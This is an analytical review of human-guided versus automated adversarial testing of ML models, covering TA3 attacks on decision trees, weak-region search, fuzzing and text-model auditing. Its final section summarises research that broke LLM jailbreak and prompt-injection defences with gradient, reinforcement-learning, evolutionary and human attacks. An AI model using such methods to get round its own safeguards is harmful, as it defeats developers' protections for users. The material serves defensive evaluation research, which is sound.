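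The tester normally starts the first round by observing the data and running the model on unaltered pictures to see how it behaves without an attack. After that, the tester usually repeats a cycle of generating attacks, inspecting them, running them and studying the results, but can move between the stages in any order.

These are the main controls:

| Control | What the tester decides |
|---|---|
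| Targets | Which pictures to attack, chosen by hand or at random |
| Pixel bounds | The limits within which the program may pick its changes |
| Number of pixels | How many pixels the program may change in one picture |
| Population size | How many candidates differential evolution keeps on its list |
| Attacks | How many attacks to run |
| Iterations | How many rounds of new candidates to produce |

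Results are easy to misread when several of these settings change at once. Raising the population size or the number of iterations makes the program search harder for the same kind of attack. If more attacks then succeed, the earlier search was too weak. Allowing more pixels makes the imagined attacker more powerful, so a higher success rate doesn't show how good the earlier search was. When Su and colleagues allowed three pixels instead of one, the share of images they could get one network to mislabel rose from 68.7% to 86.5%.

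Changing more pixels can also make an attack less visible. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a version that changes five pixels but limits how much each one changes. It altered each colour value by about 19 levels on average, whereas Su and colleagues' one-pixel attacks needed changes of 123 to 145 levels on similar networks. A tester who allows only one pixel to change would miss such attacks.

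### One round of steering

The following session is invented, but it uses displays and controls that TA3 has. A tester loads CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and runs the tree on unaltered pictures. A grid comparing the correct labels with the tree's answers shows that the tree recognises most frogs. The tester picks 20 frog pictures that the tree labelled correctly, lets the attack change one pixel anywhere in each picture, and starts it. The tree mislabels six of the altered pictures.

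TA3 draws the sequence of attacked pixels as a path across an enlarged copy of the photograph. Separate charts plot the attacked pixel's position and colour over time, with a yellow background wherever an attack succeeded. In this case, most of the successful attacks were in the lower left corner of the photograph. In the tree diagram, line thickness shows how many pictures took each branch. Five of the six frog pictures left their usual route at the same threshold.

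That threshold might be a weak point of the model, or the tester may have happened to pick frogs that lie close to it. To find out, the tester keeps the same attack settings and selects 50 new pictures that pass through the same branching point, including some birds and deer. If many of these also take the wrong branch, the weakness isn't confined to frogs. The tester might then use the pixel bounds to exclude the lower left corner and run the attack again. If it still succeeds, changes elsewhere in the picture can also fool the model.

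Jin (2025) gives a real example of that last problem in a doctoral thesis, *Improving Machine Learning Models Through Enrichment of Training Data*, which describes a revised version of TA3. Three attacks started from different positions in an image. The one that started close to a vulnerable pixel found it quickly, while the others searched for much longer and left large areas of the heat map red. Someone who saw only one of the long searches might conclude that the image was fairly robust, when the search was long only because of where it started. The revised version, which followed user feedback, gives each of the four areas its own screen.

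### Counting what an attack did

To summarise the results, Jin and Chen give each attacked picture a three-letter code. They assume a classifier with two labels, positive (P) and negative (N). The first letter is the correct label, the second is the model's prediction for the original picture, and the third is its prediction for the altered one. PPN means the model classified a positive picture correctly until the attack changed the prediction. PNP means the model misclassified a positive picture and the attack accidentally corrected the error.

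Suppose a tester attacks 100 pictures once each and gets the following results:

| Answer before the attack | Answer after the attack | Codes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | PPP 40, NNN 28 | 68 |
| Right | Wrong | PPN 8, NNP 6 | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | PNP 2, NPN 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | PNN 10, NPP 5 | 15 |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 71%. The attack-breach rate is the share of answers that changed, 17%, and the attack-failure rate is the share that stayed the same, 83%. The adversarial-impact rate counts only the correct answers that the attack made wrong, 14%. The other three changed answers were errors that the attack corrected, which Jin and Chen record separately as the unintended-perturbation rate. For a picture that the model originally got right, their model-robustness rate is the share of attacks that leave the label correct.

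The tester can also attack one picture many times. If the model originally gets the picture right and 3 of 10 attacks succeed, the attack-breach and adversarial-impact rates are both 30%, and the attack-failure and model-robustness rates are both 70%. Jin and Chen add a symbol to each rate to show whether it comes from many pictures, many attacks on one picture, or both. This helps, but the combined rates don't show how the successful attacks are distributed across pictures, which a developer would want to know. An impact rate of 52% over 1,000 pictures with 10 attacks each could mean that nearly every picture is vulnerable to about half the attacks, or that about half the pictures are vulnerable to all of them.

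Other researchers avoid counting corrections by excluding images the model already misclassifies. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), for instance, counts an attack as successful only if the model classified the image correctly beforehand. Su and colleagues reported a success rate of 68.7% on a test set that included misclassified images. When they used only correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 dataset, the rate for the same type of network fell to 22.6%. The second set also had less of the noise that lowers a classifier's confidence, so the counting method explains only part of the drop.

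A more basic limitation is that the codes allow only two labels, while all the datasets in Jin and Chen's case studies have ten. Suppose the model labels a cat as a dog before the attack and as a frog after it. If "positive" means "cat", the code is PNN, meaning the attack changed nothing. If it means "dog", the code is NPN, meaning the attack corrected an error. If it means "frog", the code is NNP, meaning the attack did harm. A ten-label version could sort the outcomes into right and wrong, but it would need a rule for changes from one wrong label to another.

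### What the case studies found

Jin and Chen tried out TA3 on trees trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing). They wanted to know whether three training settings affect a tree's resistance to attack, and whether some classes of image are more vulnerable than others.

The first setting was depth, the greatest number of branching points between the top of the tree and a leaf. The trees trained on each dataset had depths of 2, 4, 6 and 8. With CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the more accurate trees had higher attack-breach rates, but with Fashion-MNIST the order was slightly different. Ranking the trees by adversarial-impact rate changed their order for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The line for the deepest CIFAR-10 tree dropped noticeably because some successful attacks on it had corrected errors. With MNIST, the two rates were identical, so no attack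 had corrected an error.

Depth is a simpler explanation than accuracy for why some trees are easier to attack, so it would be a mistake to conclude that accuracy itself is the cause. A picture passes at most two thresholds in a tree of depth 2 and up to eight in a tree of depth 8, so it has more chances to lie close to one in the deeper tree.

A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, so it can predict at most four of the ten labels, which limits its accuracy to about 40% when the classes are equally common. Yet on CIFAR-10, the tree of depth 2 was more accurate than the tree of depth 4. This surprising result suggests that chance plays a part. Training and testing several trees at each depth would make the comparison more reliable.

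The second setting was the minimum sample split, the smallest group of training pictures that the training program may divide further. A higher minimum gives a coarser tree. On Fashion-MNIST, minimums of 2, 5, 10 and 20 gave accuracies of 69.3%, 67.4%, 65.9% and 64.2%, and Jin and Chen found that the attack measures followed the same order. The one exception was the tree with a minimum of 10, which had an unusual pattern of corrected errors late in the run. Jin and Chen suggest that the attacks had moved into an area of the image where this tree tends to make mistakes. A person might notice this pattern in a chart and follow it up, for example by confining the next attack to that area, but Jin and Chen report no such follow-up.

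The third setting limits how many features the training program considers each time it chooses a threshold. Limits of 2, 5, 10 and 40 gave accuracies of 53.9%, 60.4%, 62.5% and 69.3% on Fashion-MNIST. If these trees read 15 components, a limit of 40 has no effect, which would explain why the last accuracy matches the best one in the previous test. The model-robustness rate rose with accuracy. Many of the attacks on the two least accurate trees corrected errors, as expected given how many errors those trees make. On another measure, the trees with limits of 5 and 10 were in the opposite order, but it is labeled the attack-failure rate in the text and the attack-breach rate in the chart, so it isn't clear which tree did better.

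To compare classes, Jin and Chen attacked 100 randomly chosen images from each and coloured a chart by how many attacks succeeded at each step. The colours varied more between classes for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and Jin and Chen take this as evidence that classes differ in vulnerability. Some of the variation will be due to chance. Even if all ten classes had a true breach rate of 30%, the highest and lowest success counts in samples of 100 images per class would differ by about 14 on average.

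Su and colleagues found clearer patterns in neural networks. Their attack could get cats labelled as dogs much more easily than as cars, and on the original CIFAR-10 images it often got ships labelled as aeroplanes but seldom the reverse. They found these patterns without steering the attack, by running it on every pair of labels and counting the successes.

### Whether steering made a difference

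The case studies show that TA3 works and that its charts show things that a single success rate would not, but they don't show that steering helps. A short script could have trained the same trees, run the same attack on each and drawn the same charts. Jin and Chen chose their questions before the runs started, and they describe no case in which something on the screen led a tester to an attack that an automatic run would have missed.

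Jin and Chen also report no user study and no comparison of steered and unsteered runs. A simple way to compare them would be to give the same number of model runs to testers using TA3 and to a program that varies the same settings at random, then count how many different weaknesses each finds. They argue that the complexity of the work confirms the need for better support. That complexity is a reason to make testers' work easier, but it doesn't show that testers would find more failures than a program.

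Jin's thesis compares guided with random choices, but in a tool for improving models rather than attacking them. The tool, iGAiVA, was first used with a classifier that sorts requests to a company's support desk. A developer studies charts of the classifier's errors and picks a problem area. A language model then writes new training messages similar to those in that area. For comparison, Jin also had the language model imitate messages chosen at random.

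| Result of ten experiments with each method | Guided by charts | Random |
|---|---|---|
| The targeted class improved | 10 | 7 |
| The classifier as a whole improved | 7 | 4 |
| Both improved | 7 | 2 |

The developer's choices seem to have been better, and gains in the targeted class were larger, at 2.1% to 14.8% compared with −1.6% to 7.9%. Jin considers it unlikely that chance explains the improvements, but this is a little too confident with only ten experiments per method. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of 7 to 2 or more, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time.

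A second application, which recognised activities such as cycling from wrist-sensor data, gave weaker results. When Jin added 124 artificial recordings of cycling, the model recognised cycling no better with guided choice than with random choice, whichever of three methods generated the recordings. With 638 recordings, guided choice did better on the data set aside for the final test with two of the methods, by at most 1.4 percentage points, and equally well with the third. Together, the two applications give some reason to think that a person with good charts can choose better than chance. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and a program that picked the areas with the most errors would have been a fairer comparison.

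### What other models would need

Jin and Chen describe TA3 as a demonstration, and its design depends heavily on decision trees. They expect the displays to vary with the data type, model type and attack algorithm. For white-box testing, they recommend a separate system for each family of models with the same internal structure, offering as many attack algorithms as apply to that family. For black-box testing, one more general interface might do, since there is no internal structure to draw. They also want a common programming interface so that developers don't have to build each system from scratch. They plan to study neural networks, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models next.

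They reasonably expect some families of models to be hard to visualise. A decision tree of depth 8 has at most 255 branching points, which fit on a large screen, and a tester can read the rule at each one. A neural network for the same photographs may have millions of parameters, none of which means much alone. A tester could still use some of TA3's displays with a neural network, because the altered pictures, the path of the attacked pixel and the three-letter codes don't depend on the model's internals, but there is no obvious counterpart to the diagram that shows where a picture of a frog went down the wrong branch.

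Most visual tools for neural networks have other purposes. TensorBoard, part of Google's TensorFlow software, displays a network's structure and lets developers follow data through it. *VibE* (2025) is a visual workflow for analysing the errors of computer-vision models in subgroups of images. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 184 papers on such tools. They cite tools for decision trees, random forests, recurrent networks (which process sequences) and language models. For each paper, they recorded whether users had actually changed the data or the model after looking at the display, or whether the tool's designers only imagined that they might.

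Xing and colleagues surveyed papers from only one conference series on visualisation and excluded studies that did not present a working tool, yet they call their evidence for the merits of these tools "unequivocal". Researchers who build a tool and find it useless also seldom publish a paper about it. The survey is a good guide to how people use visual tools, but readers can't learn from it how well the same people would have done with a script and a table of results.

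Testers can't follow a neural network's calculations directly, as they can with a readable tree, so they often rely on explanation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced the answer. McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* that attackers can manipulate these maps too. A tester who follows a misleading map could spend a long time attacking the wrong part of the picture, so the maps also need testing.

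Visual patterns can also be used without a person to read them. Liao's thesis *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (2024) examines whether a model's answers stay the same after small input changes that should make no difference. Like Jin and Chen, Liao objects that one or a few accuracy figures reveal too little about how a model behaves, and proposes examining visual patterns in the test results. But Liao finds that judging models by these patterns can be automatic, more reliable and more consistent. If that holds for attacks, a developer could get much of the detail that Jin and Chen want without having an expert study every chart.

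## What a weak region is and how experts find one

A weak region is a set of inputs that someone can describe and on which the model fails more often than it does overall. The tester in the invented TA3 session was looking for one when they saw the model fail on several frogs at the same threshold and tried 50 new pictures there. Jin and Chen's second premise is that people who test ordinary software know where such regions are likely to be. Their third is that people who test models could know this too.

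A weak region is a set of pictures on which attacks succeed more often than on others, described in words or numbers that a tester can use to collect new members. For example, "frog pictures in which component 3 is slightly below 120" is a weak region if attacks succeed more often on those pictures, even if they fail on most of them. Knowing a weak region helps a developer predict which untested pictures are more vulnerable, whereas a single adversarial input shows only one failure. A list of 50 altered frog pictures isn't a weak region, because a tester can't use it to find more.

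### The gain from a good guess

The gain from testing inside a region is the region's share of all failures divided by its share of all inputs. To see why, call the overall failure rate p, and suppose the region contains a share s of the inputs and a share f of the failures. Out of N inputs, the model fails on p·N, and f·p·N of those failures lie among the region's s·N inputs. The failure rate inside the region is therefore

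(f · p · N) / (s · N) = (f / s) · p

and f/s is the gain.

Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 10,000, and one region contains 1% of the inputs and half of the failures. Out of a million inputs, the model fails on 100. The region contains 10,000 of the inputs and 50 of the failures, so the model fails on 1 in 200 inputs there. That is 50 times the overall rate, so the gain is 50. A tester drawing inputs at random needs 200 tests on average to see a failure inside the region, compared with 10,000 across all inputs.

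The other 50 failures are scattered among the 990,000 inputs outside the region. A tester who searches only inside the region will miss them, and repairing the region completely only lowers the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

A high gain also means little unless we know what share of the failures the region covers. A region of one failing picture has a failure rate of 100%, so its gain is 10,000, the highest possible for this model, but it covers only one of the 100 failures.

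Both shares also depend on where the inputs come from. If they come from ordinary users, a region with 1% of the inputs is a small part of what the model will face, but an attacker can choose to send only inputs from that region. When the tester is worried about attackers, the gain shows how much search effort the tester saves by focusing on the region, but not how much harm the region could cause.

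### What a wrong guess costs

If the expert picks a different region that also contains 1% of the inputs but only 0.1% of the failures, the gain is 0.1, and tests there fail 1 time in 100,000. The table shows how many failures a tester can expect from 10,000 tests of the same model.

| Where the tests go | Right region | Wrong region |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, at random | 1 | 1 |
| Only the chosen region | 50 | 0.1 |
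| Half in the region, half at random | 25.5 | 0.55 |

An expert who picked the right region only once in 55 attempts would, on average, find as many failures as a random tester. But most of those attempts would find no failures, and a developer usually has one model to test and one budget. Random testing has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in 10,000 tests. An expert who puts every test into a single region has to pick the right one about 59% of the time to match that.

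Giving up on a guess early helps a great deal. In the right region, the chance of running 1,000 tests without a failure is under 1%, so a tester who has seen none by then can be fairly sure the guess was wrong and try another. The budget covers ten such guesses. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Clark and colleagues, reports that teams looking for software bugs were more effective when they followed a similar policy. The teams did the minimum needed to start automated analysis on many targets before anyone spent more time on a particular one.

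Chance can also make a region look weak. Suppose a classifier fails on 10% of pictures of every kind, and a tester sorts 1,000 pictures into 100 groups of ten. By chance, about seven of the groups will contain three or more failures, and a tester who looks only at those groups will think the model fails on at least 30% of pictures like these. On new pictures that match the same descriptions, the model would fail about 10% of the time. This is why the tester in the frog session needed 50 new pictures, and why someone who finds a region by looking at failures shouldn't use the same failures to measure it.

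### Ways to guide a search

Choosing the targets is the most direct form of guidance and the main one in TA3. Jin and Chen have the tester pick one picture that the model classifies correctly and one that it misclassifies. They think the misclassified picture may be the more serious risk, since it is probably easier to perturb. They also count the tester's control over the charts as indirect steering, because what testers see in one round influences which targets they choose in the next.

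A tester can also supply starting examples. Many search programs work by altering inputs they already have, so they depend on the quality of those inputs. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) describes an automated bug-finder that started from the single word "fuzz" when nobody supplied a better input.

A third possibility is to allow only changes that keep an input valid. This matters little for photographs, since any grid of pixel values is still a picture, but in a loan application the monthly and yearly income have to agree, so a search that changes only one of them produces an invalid form. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit for such cases. The user lists the permitted changes and any rules that connect one part of the input to another, and the program looks for a sequence of permitted changes that makes the model fail.

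Eykholt and colleagues also trained a model without such limits. They taught it to resist attacks that altered its internal numbers directly, mostly in ways that no real input could produce. Its accuracy on valid attacked inputs rose only from 19% to 29%, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92% to 82%.

A well-chosen limit also makes the search smaller. If the permitted change is to rotate a photograph, the optimiser has to find one number, the angle, instead of 3,072 pixel values. In Demetrio, Biggio and Roli's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), people likewise define the valid changes and an optimiser chooses among them.

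To test a model that takes text, a tester can name a topic, such as double negatives or prices in a foreign currency, and have a language model write inputs about it. The tester only needs to suspect that the topic is difficult for the model being tested.

The last form is to redefine the goal of the search, as *Ijon* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2020) did for fuzzing. A modern fuzzer generates many inputs, keeps those that make the program execute a piece of code that no earlier input reached, and alters them further. Suppose the program is a maze game with a bug at the exit. The first few inputs run the code for moving up, down, left and right, and after that the fuzzer gets the same feedback whether the player is at the entrance or one step from the exit. With *Ijon*, a person adds one line of code that reports the player's position to the fuzzer. The fuzzer then treats every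 new position as progress and works its way through the maze.

### People and automated bug-finders

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that people can help an automated search. They used 85 programs from a US government contest for automated bug-finders. Each program took text input and had at least one deliberate security flaw. The automatic part of their system combined a fuzzer with a solver, which finds inputs that satisfy conditions the fuzzer can't get past. More than 300 people from an online job site, who needed no knowledge of computing, and five computer science undergraduates also took part. They saw earlier sessions with a program and had to make the program do something new.

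| Set-up | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers alone | 0 | 47% |
| Online workers and undergraduates | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and solver | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, solver and people | 56 | 53% |

Adding people to the full automatic system raised the number of crashed programs from 36 to 56. The people alone reached more code than the fuzzer did but crashed almost no programs. They typed sensible inputs, which the fuzzer altered into ones the programmers hadn't expected.

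One program, for example, was a calculator that showed only a blank prompt. The workers gradually realised that it accepted mathematical expressions and typed in some valid ones. Starting from these, the fuzzer added a symbol the workers had missed and crashed the program within an hour. It found no crash in an hour when it started from the solver's inputs. Another program took pizza orders and required customers to choose the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. People reached 52% of its code, while the automatic system reached 19%.

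Human help was less useful where common sense didn't apply. Six of the programs needed technical knowledge and did nothing an ordinary person would recognise as meaningful. The fuzzer crashed one of these six on its own, one with human help, and three with the solver.

This supports the second premise, though in a form that Jin and Chen might not expect. The workers didn't know where the bugs were, but they knew how pizzas and calculators work, and that knowledge got the fuzzer into parts of the program it couldn't otherwise reach. The computer decided when to ask for help and what to do with the answers. The five undergraduates who served as the experts contributed only 115 inputs on 23 programs and barely changed the medians, although they found one bug by themselves, by giving a variable a blank name. Five students are too few to show whether expertise helps.

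The method of Aschermann and colleagues needs a more knowledgeable person to take a more active part, because someone has to read the code to know which line to add. Their annotated fuzzers could complete levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and solved many programs from the same government contest that had resisted both automatic and human-guided attempts. The researchers already knew that these cases were hard for a fuzzer, so the results show that guidance can remove an obstacle, but not how often such obstacles keep a fuzzer from finding a bug.

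Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIJon*, looked into that with a public collection of 138 bugs that its designers had put back into nine real programs, such as the database SQLite. An unguided fuzzer could regularly reach the faulty code for 72 of them within 24 hours. To set off a bug, the fuzzer must also produce values that are wrong in a particular way. They annotated the code around these 72 bugs, once by hand and once with language models, to lead the fuzzer towards those values. They ran every version ten times, for 24 hours each time, on the same number of processor cores.

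The fuzzer triggered 38 bugs without guidance, 37 with handwritten annotations, and 34 with annotations written by language models. Of the bugs found both without guidance and with handwritten annotations, the fuzzer found 14 faster with the annotations and 19 faster without them.

This result is striking because Vadayath and colleagues knew exactly where the bugs were, so their guidance was better than any real expert's could be. They traced much of the trouble to the way a fuzzer divides its time. An annotation makes more inputs look interesting, so the fuzzer spends more time on the annotated code and less elsewhere. In an image library, the fuzzer triggered one bug after reaching it 4 million times, but the annotation had brought the fuzzer back nearly 60 million more times by the end of the day. In another library, the unguided fuzzer reached a bug almost 7 million times and triggered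 it. The guided fuzzer spent so much time on a neighbouring bug that it reached this one only about 400,000 times and didn't trigger it.

Vadayath and colleagues got mixed results on 15 bugs in SQLite even when they annotated one bug at a time, which should have prevented the competition. For one bug, the annotation was in the right place and directed the fuzzer toward new values of a certain variable, but it provided almost no information because 2,978 of the 2,995 saved inputs that reached that spot gave the same value.

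The experiment was somewhat unfavourable to guidance because it left out the bugs that the unguided fuzzer couldn't reach, where a hint might help most. Chance could also easily produce a difference of one bug. Still, the experiment shows that knowing the weak region isn't enough. The calculation of the gain assumes that a tester can draw inputs from the region at will and will leave once there is nothing more to find there, and the annotated fuzzer did neither.

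Software can also provide the guidance. On the 18 *Super Mario Bros.* levels that Vadayath and colleagues' fuzzers completed, annotations from a language model were about as good as those Aschermann and colleagues wrote themselves. The fuzzer using the language model's annotations took 0.96 times as long on average, though the ratio for individual levels ranged from about a third to more than four. In *SandPuppy*, Paliath, Trickel and colleagues describe a program that automatically picks out the variables worth reporting, because having people read and annotate code limits how much code anyone can test.

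### Testers with and without a script

In a separate line of experiments, researchers have studied people who test software by hand. In exploratory testing, the tester uses the program, follows up anything suspicious and draws on experience to decide what to try next. In test-case-based testing, the tester writes down the steps and expected results before running the test. Exploratory testing is close to what Jin and Chen have in mind, because the tester revises the search after every result.

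Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, had 51 students test a text editor both by exploratory testing and with pre-designed test cases. The students found about as many defects with each method. Exploratory testing was more efficient only because it saved the time spent designing test cases. The experiment repeated an earlier one with 79 students, in which there was also no significant difference in the number of defects found.

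*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) reports four experiments with 24 practitioners and 46 students, in which the exploratory testers found significantly more defects. Including working testers might explain the difference between the studies' results, since exploratory testing is supposed to draw on experience, but the studies differed in other ways too.

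Even the favourable result supports the second premise only indirectly, because the experiments compare two ways of applying human judgement. Both groups consisted of people, and people who write test cases in advance also use knowledge of where programs tend to break. The experiments would have tested Jin and Chen's argument more directly if a third group had used an automated tool.

### Guided testing of models

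The third premise is that people could do for models what they do for programs. Andersen and Maalej (2023), in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, list this as an established practice called "Trick the Model". People edit inputs or make up new ones, look especially for wrong answers that the model is very confident in, and then collect training examples to correct these errors. Andersen and Maalej note that the tester has to understand what the model has learned, and suggest explanation tools to help. Their catalogue describes the practice but doesn't measure how well it works.

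*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) measured it on a small scale, for hostile attacks. The paper targeted the kind of classifier that filters spam and abuse, which users have good reason to try to fool. In the pilot, the classifier judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and an attack had to change the classifier's answer without changing the sentence's meaning.

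Automated attacks on text are bad at preserving its meaning. One attack that You and Lowd tried replaced "bad" with "good" in a sentence ending in "that's a bad sign". The classifier correctly changed its answer from negative to positive, because the sentence now meant the opposite. You and Lowd cite an earlier finding that 90% of automated attacks on text either changed the meaning or confused readers.

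They compared four ways of working:

| Method | What the person does | What the program provides |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | Reads and rates the result | The whole attack |
| Manual | Rewrites the sentence | The classifier's answer |
| Select | Chooses or types replacements for up to five words | Key words, suggested replacements and the classifier's answer |
| Saliency | Rewrites the sentence freely | A map of the most influential words and the classifier's answer |

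In one of the sentences, four friends are promised "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". The automated attack identified this phrase as the part to change, but replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate". A person who saw the failed attempt wrote "Pabst cheap beer" instead, and the classifier labeled the sentence negative with 83% confidence.

This nearly reverses Jin and Chen's division of labour. The program located the weak spot, and the expert supplied something that fitted it. The expert contributed a sense of what English speakers would accept, which the program lacked.

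Across 532 adversarial examples, the automated attacks succeeded most often and the manual ones least often, and the two mixed methods succeeded almost as often as the automated ones. Sentences that people had worked on scored higher for grammar and plausibility. People needed fewer queries to the classifier than the programs but put more effort into each sentence.

These results are preliminary because You and Lowd were their own test subjects and rated their own sentences. They knew which method had produced each sentence and hoped for a particular result. An outsider might disagree with them about, for example, whether "cheap" preserves the tone of the beer sentence. They planned a study with about 54 participants and independent raters to settle such questions.

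Larger user studies exist for ordinary errors. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, in which the tester writes a few test sentences on a topic and a language model proposes more like them. The program runs these on the model under test and lists the likely failures first. The tester confirms or rejects them, and the confirmed failures become the examples for the next round. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that AdaTest made people five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as existing approaches did.

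That is a large effect, but it comes from adding a language model to a person's work. Jin and Chen's premise concerns what the person contributes, and measuring that would require letting the model propose, judge and refine tests by itself for the same length of time.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to AdaTest, has the same gap. It introduced AdaTest++, a version of the tool that gives testers more support for following up their own hunches. Participants used it on the language model GPT-3 and on a commercial program that rates the sentiment of a text. They found failures on 26 topics, some of which earlier audits had hardly reported. The study was mainly qualitative, and it is better evidence of how people search than of how much they add.

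*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the comparison needed for the third premise. It presents AdaVision, a program that lets a tester describe a group of pictures in words, then fetches matching pictures from a very large collection and runs the model on them. The tester marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong, and the program looks for more pictures of the kind that fail. The groups people found this way had failure rates two to three times as high as the groups that automatic methods found by clustering the model's errors.

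In this comparison, people with a good tool beat an algorithm at finding weak regions. However, the comparison measures the failure rate within each group, and a small group can have a very high failure rate while containing few of the model's failures. It also concerns unaltered pictures that the model gets wrong, whereas an attacker who can alter pixels isn't limited to groups that people can describe in words.

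### Finding weak regions automatically

The main alternative to an expert is a program that learns from past failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor that achieved a gain of over 3,000 on the simulated humanoid, but it only scored each starting position. It did not describe the dangerous positions, so a developer would still have had to work out what they had in common.

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, had a program produce the description as well. They tested systems whose inputs are numbers, including an aircraft autopilot and a program that shares out network capacity among video calls and other traffic. A single test of such a system can take a long time. Their method works in four steps:

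1. Run the system on a set of generated inputs, and record for each one how clearly it passed or failed.
2. Train several models to predict that result from the input.
3. Generate many more inputs and label them with the predictions of whichever model is currently the most accurate, running the real system only when a prediction is too close to call.
4. Learn simple if-then rules that separate the failures from the passes.

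According to one rule, the autopilot fails to reach the required altitude if the pilot keeps the nose steeply down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. These conditions define a weak region because anyone can use them to generate new failures.

The rules were right for 83% of inputs on average. Their precision, which is the failure rate inside the region, was 72%. Their recall, which is the region's share of all failures, was 88%. If 30% of the generated inputs failed, a precision of 72% would mean a gain of 2.4. The gain can't be very high when failures are that common, but only 12% of the failures would fall outside the region.

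A program can find where a system fails, but someone who knows the domain still has to decide whether it should have succeeded. The rule about the autopilot, for example, doesn't describe a fault. No aircraft climbs with its nose down and its engine idling, and Jodat and colleagues confirmed from the aircraft's handbook that the pilot is supposed to prevent this. They call such failures spurious, and they looked for them so that testers could stop wasting time on them. For the network program, an expert confirmed that a rule about three heavily loaded classes of traffic described an overload that no design could handle.

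None of these systems faced an attacker. The method also relies on a score that shows how close each test came to failing. It relies on inputs with a modest number of meaningful quantities, such as the throttle setting, because a rule about 3,072 pixel values might be accurate but would be unreadable.

For images, researchers have therefore developed slice discovery, in which an algorithm looks for groups ("slices") of similar pictures on which the model makes many errors. The algorithm usually measures similarity using numbers that a neural network computes for each picture, so the slices it finds have no descriptions. A person looks at the pictures in a slice and guesses what they have in common, for instance that they all show bicycles at night. The slice becomes a weak region only once it has such a description, which a developer can use to collect more pictures.

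In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices from two leading algorithms and asked them to say where an object-detection model did badly. The algorithms helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but the participants had difficulty forming hypotheses. The task is hard because twenty pictures of bicycles at night are also pictures of streets, wet roads and small objects, and any of these might be what confuses the model. A developer who relies on a wrong description will collect the wrong pictures. The easiest safeguard is to gather new pictures that fit the description, along with some that fit a rival one, and see which ones the model fails on.

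## Human and automated attackers compared

The guided searches described so far mostly targeted undefended models. Many developers add a defence, such as extra training on adversarial inputs or an input filter, and then report how few attacks get past it. A low success rate is good evidence for the defence only if the attacker was capable. Researchers have tested these defences with both human and automated attackers, first on image classifiers and more recently on language models.

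### When experts wrote the attack and computers ran it

For several years, defences for image classifiers failed in a similar way. Developers tested a new defence with a standard attack such as projected gradient descent, found that the attack seldom worked, and published their results. An expert then read the code, worked out why the attack had failed, and turned the attack into an adaptive one that broke the defence.

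*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. According to the paper, breaking a single defence usually doesn't count as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break several at once. Carlini and Wagner broke ten in one 2017 paper; Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight in 2018; and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020.

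The most common reason for a false claim that a defence worked was gradient masking, in which the defence hides the slope that an attack algorithm follows. Experts could often spot this in the code, but they didn't then look for the right pixels by hand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recall that algorithms needing little computation broke these defences far more effectively than any person could, and that the best approach was usually for a person to write code for the search and run it.

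In 2020, Croce and Hein automated part of the expert's work with AutoAttack, a fixed set of different attacks that need no manual tuning. A developer who runs all of them is less likely to be misled by one badly chosen attack. Someone still has to write a new attack when none of the fixed ones can handle a defence.

Jin and Chen could reasonably cite this history as support, since expert guidance decided whether the attack worked. But the experts guided the attack by rewriting its algorithm, whereas a TA3 tester chooses pictures and settings for an algorithm that stays the same.

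### One algorithm against hundreds of people

Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers compare more favourably with automated ones when the target is a language model. They describe the existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and hard to tune, and say that expert humans routinely do better. They tested 12 recent defences by attacking them.

Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get an answer that the model's developer has forbidden. Others target prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

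"The Attacker Moves Second" drew on a gradient method, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and human attackers, using whichever was expected to work best against each defence. Its success rate of over 90% against most of the defences is therefore strong evidence that they are weak, but very little evidence about which kind of attacker is better.

The evolutionary search resembles the one in TA3 but uses language models instead of arithmetic. One language model rewrites earlier candidates, another rates each result from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied set of the best candidates for the next round. The search can query the target up to 800 times.

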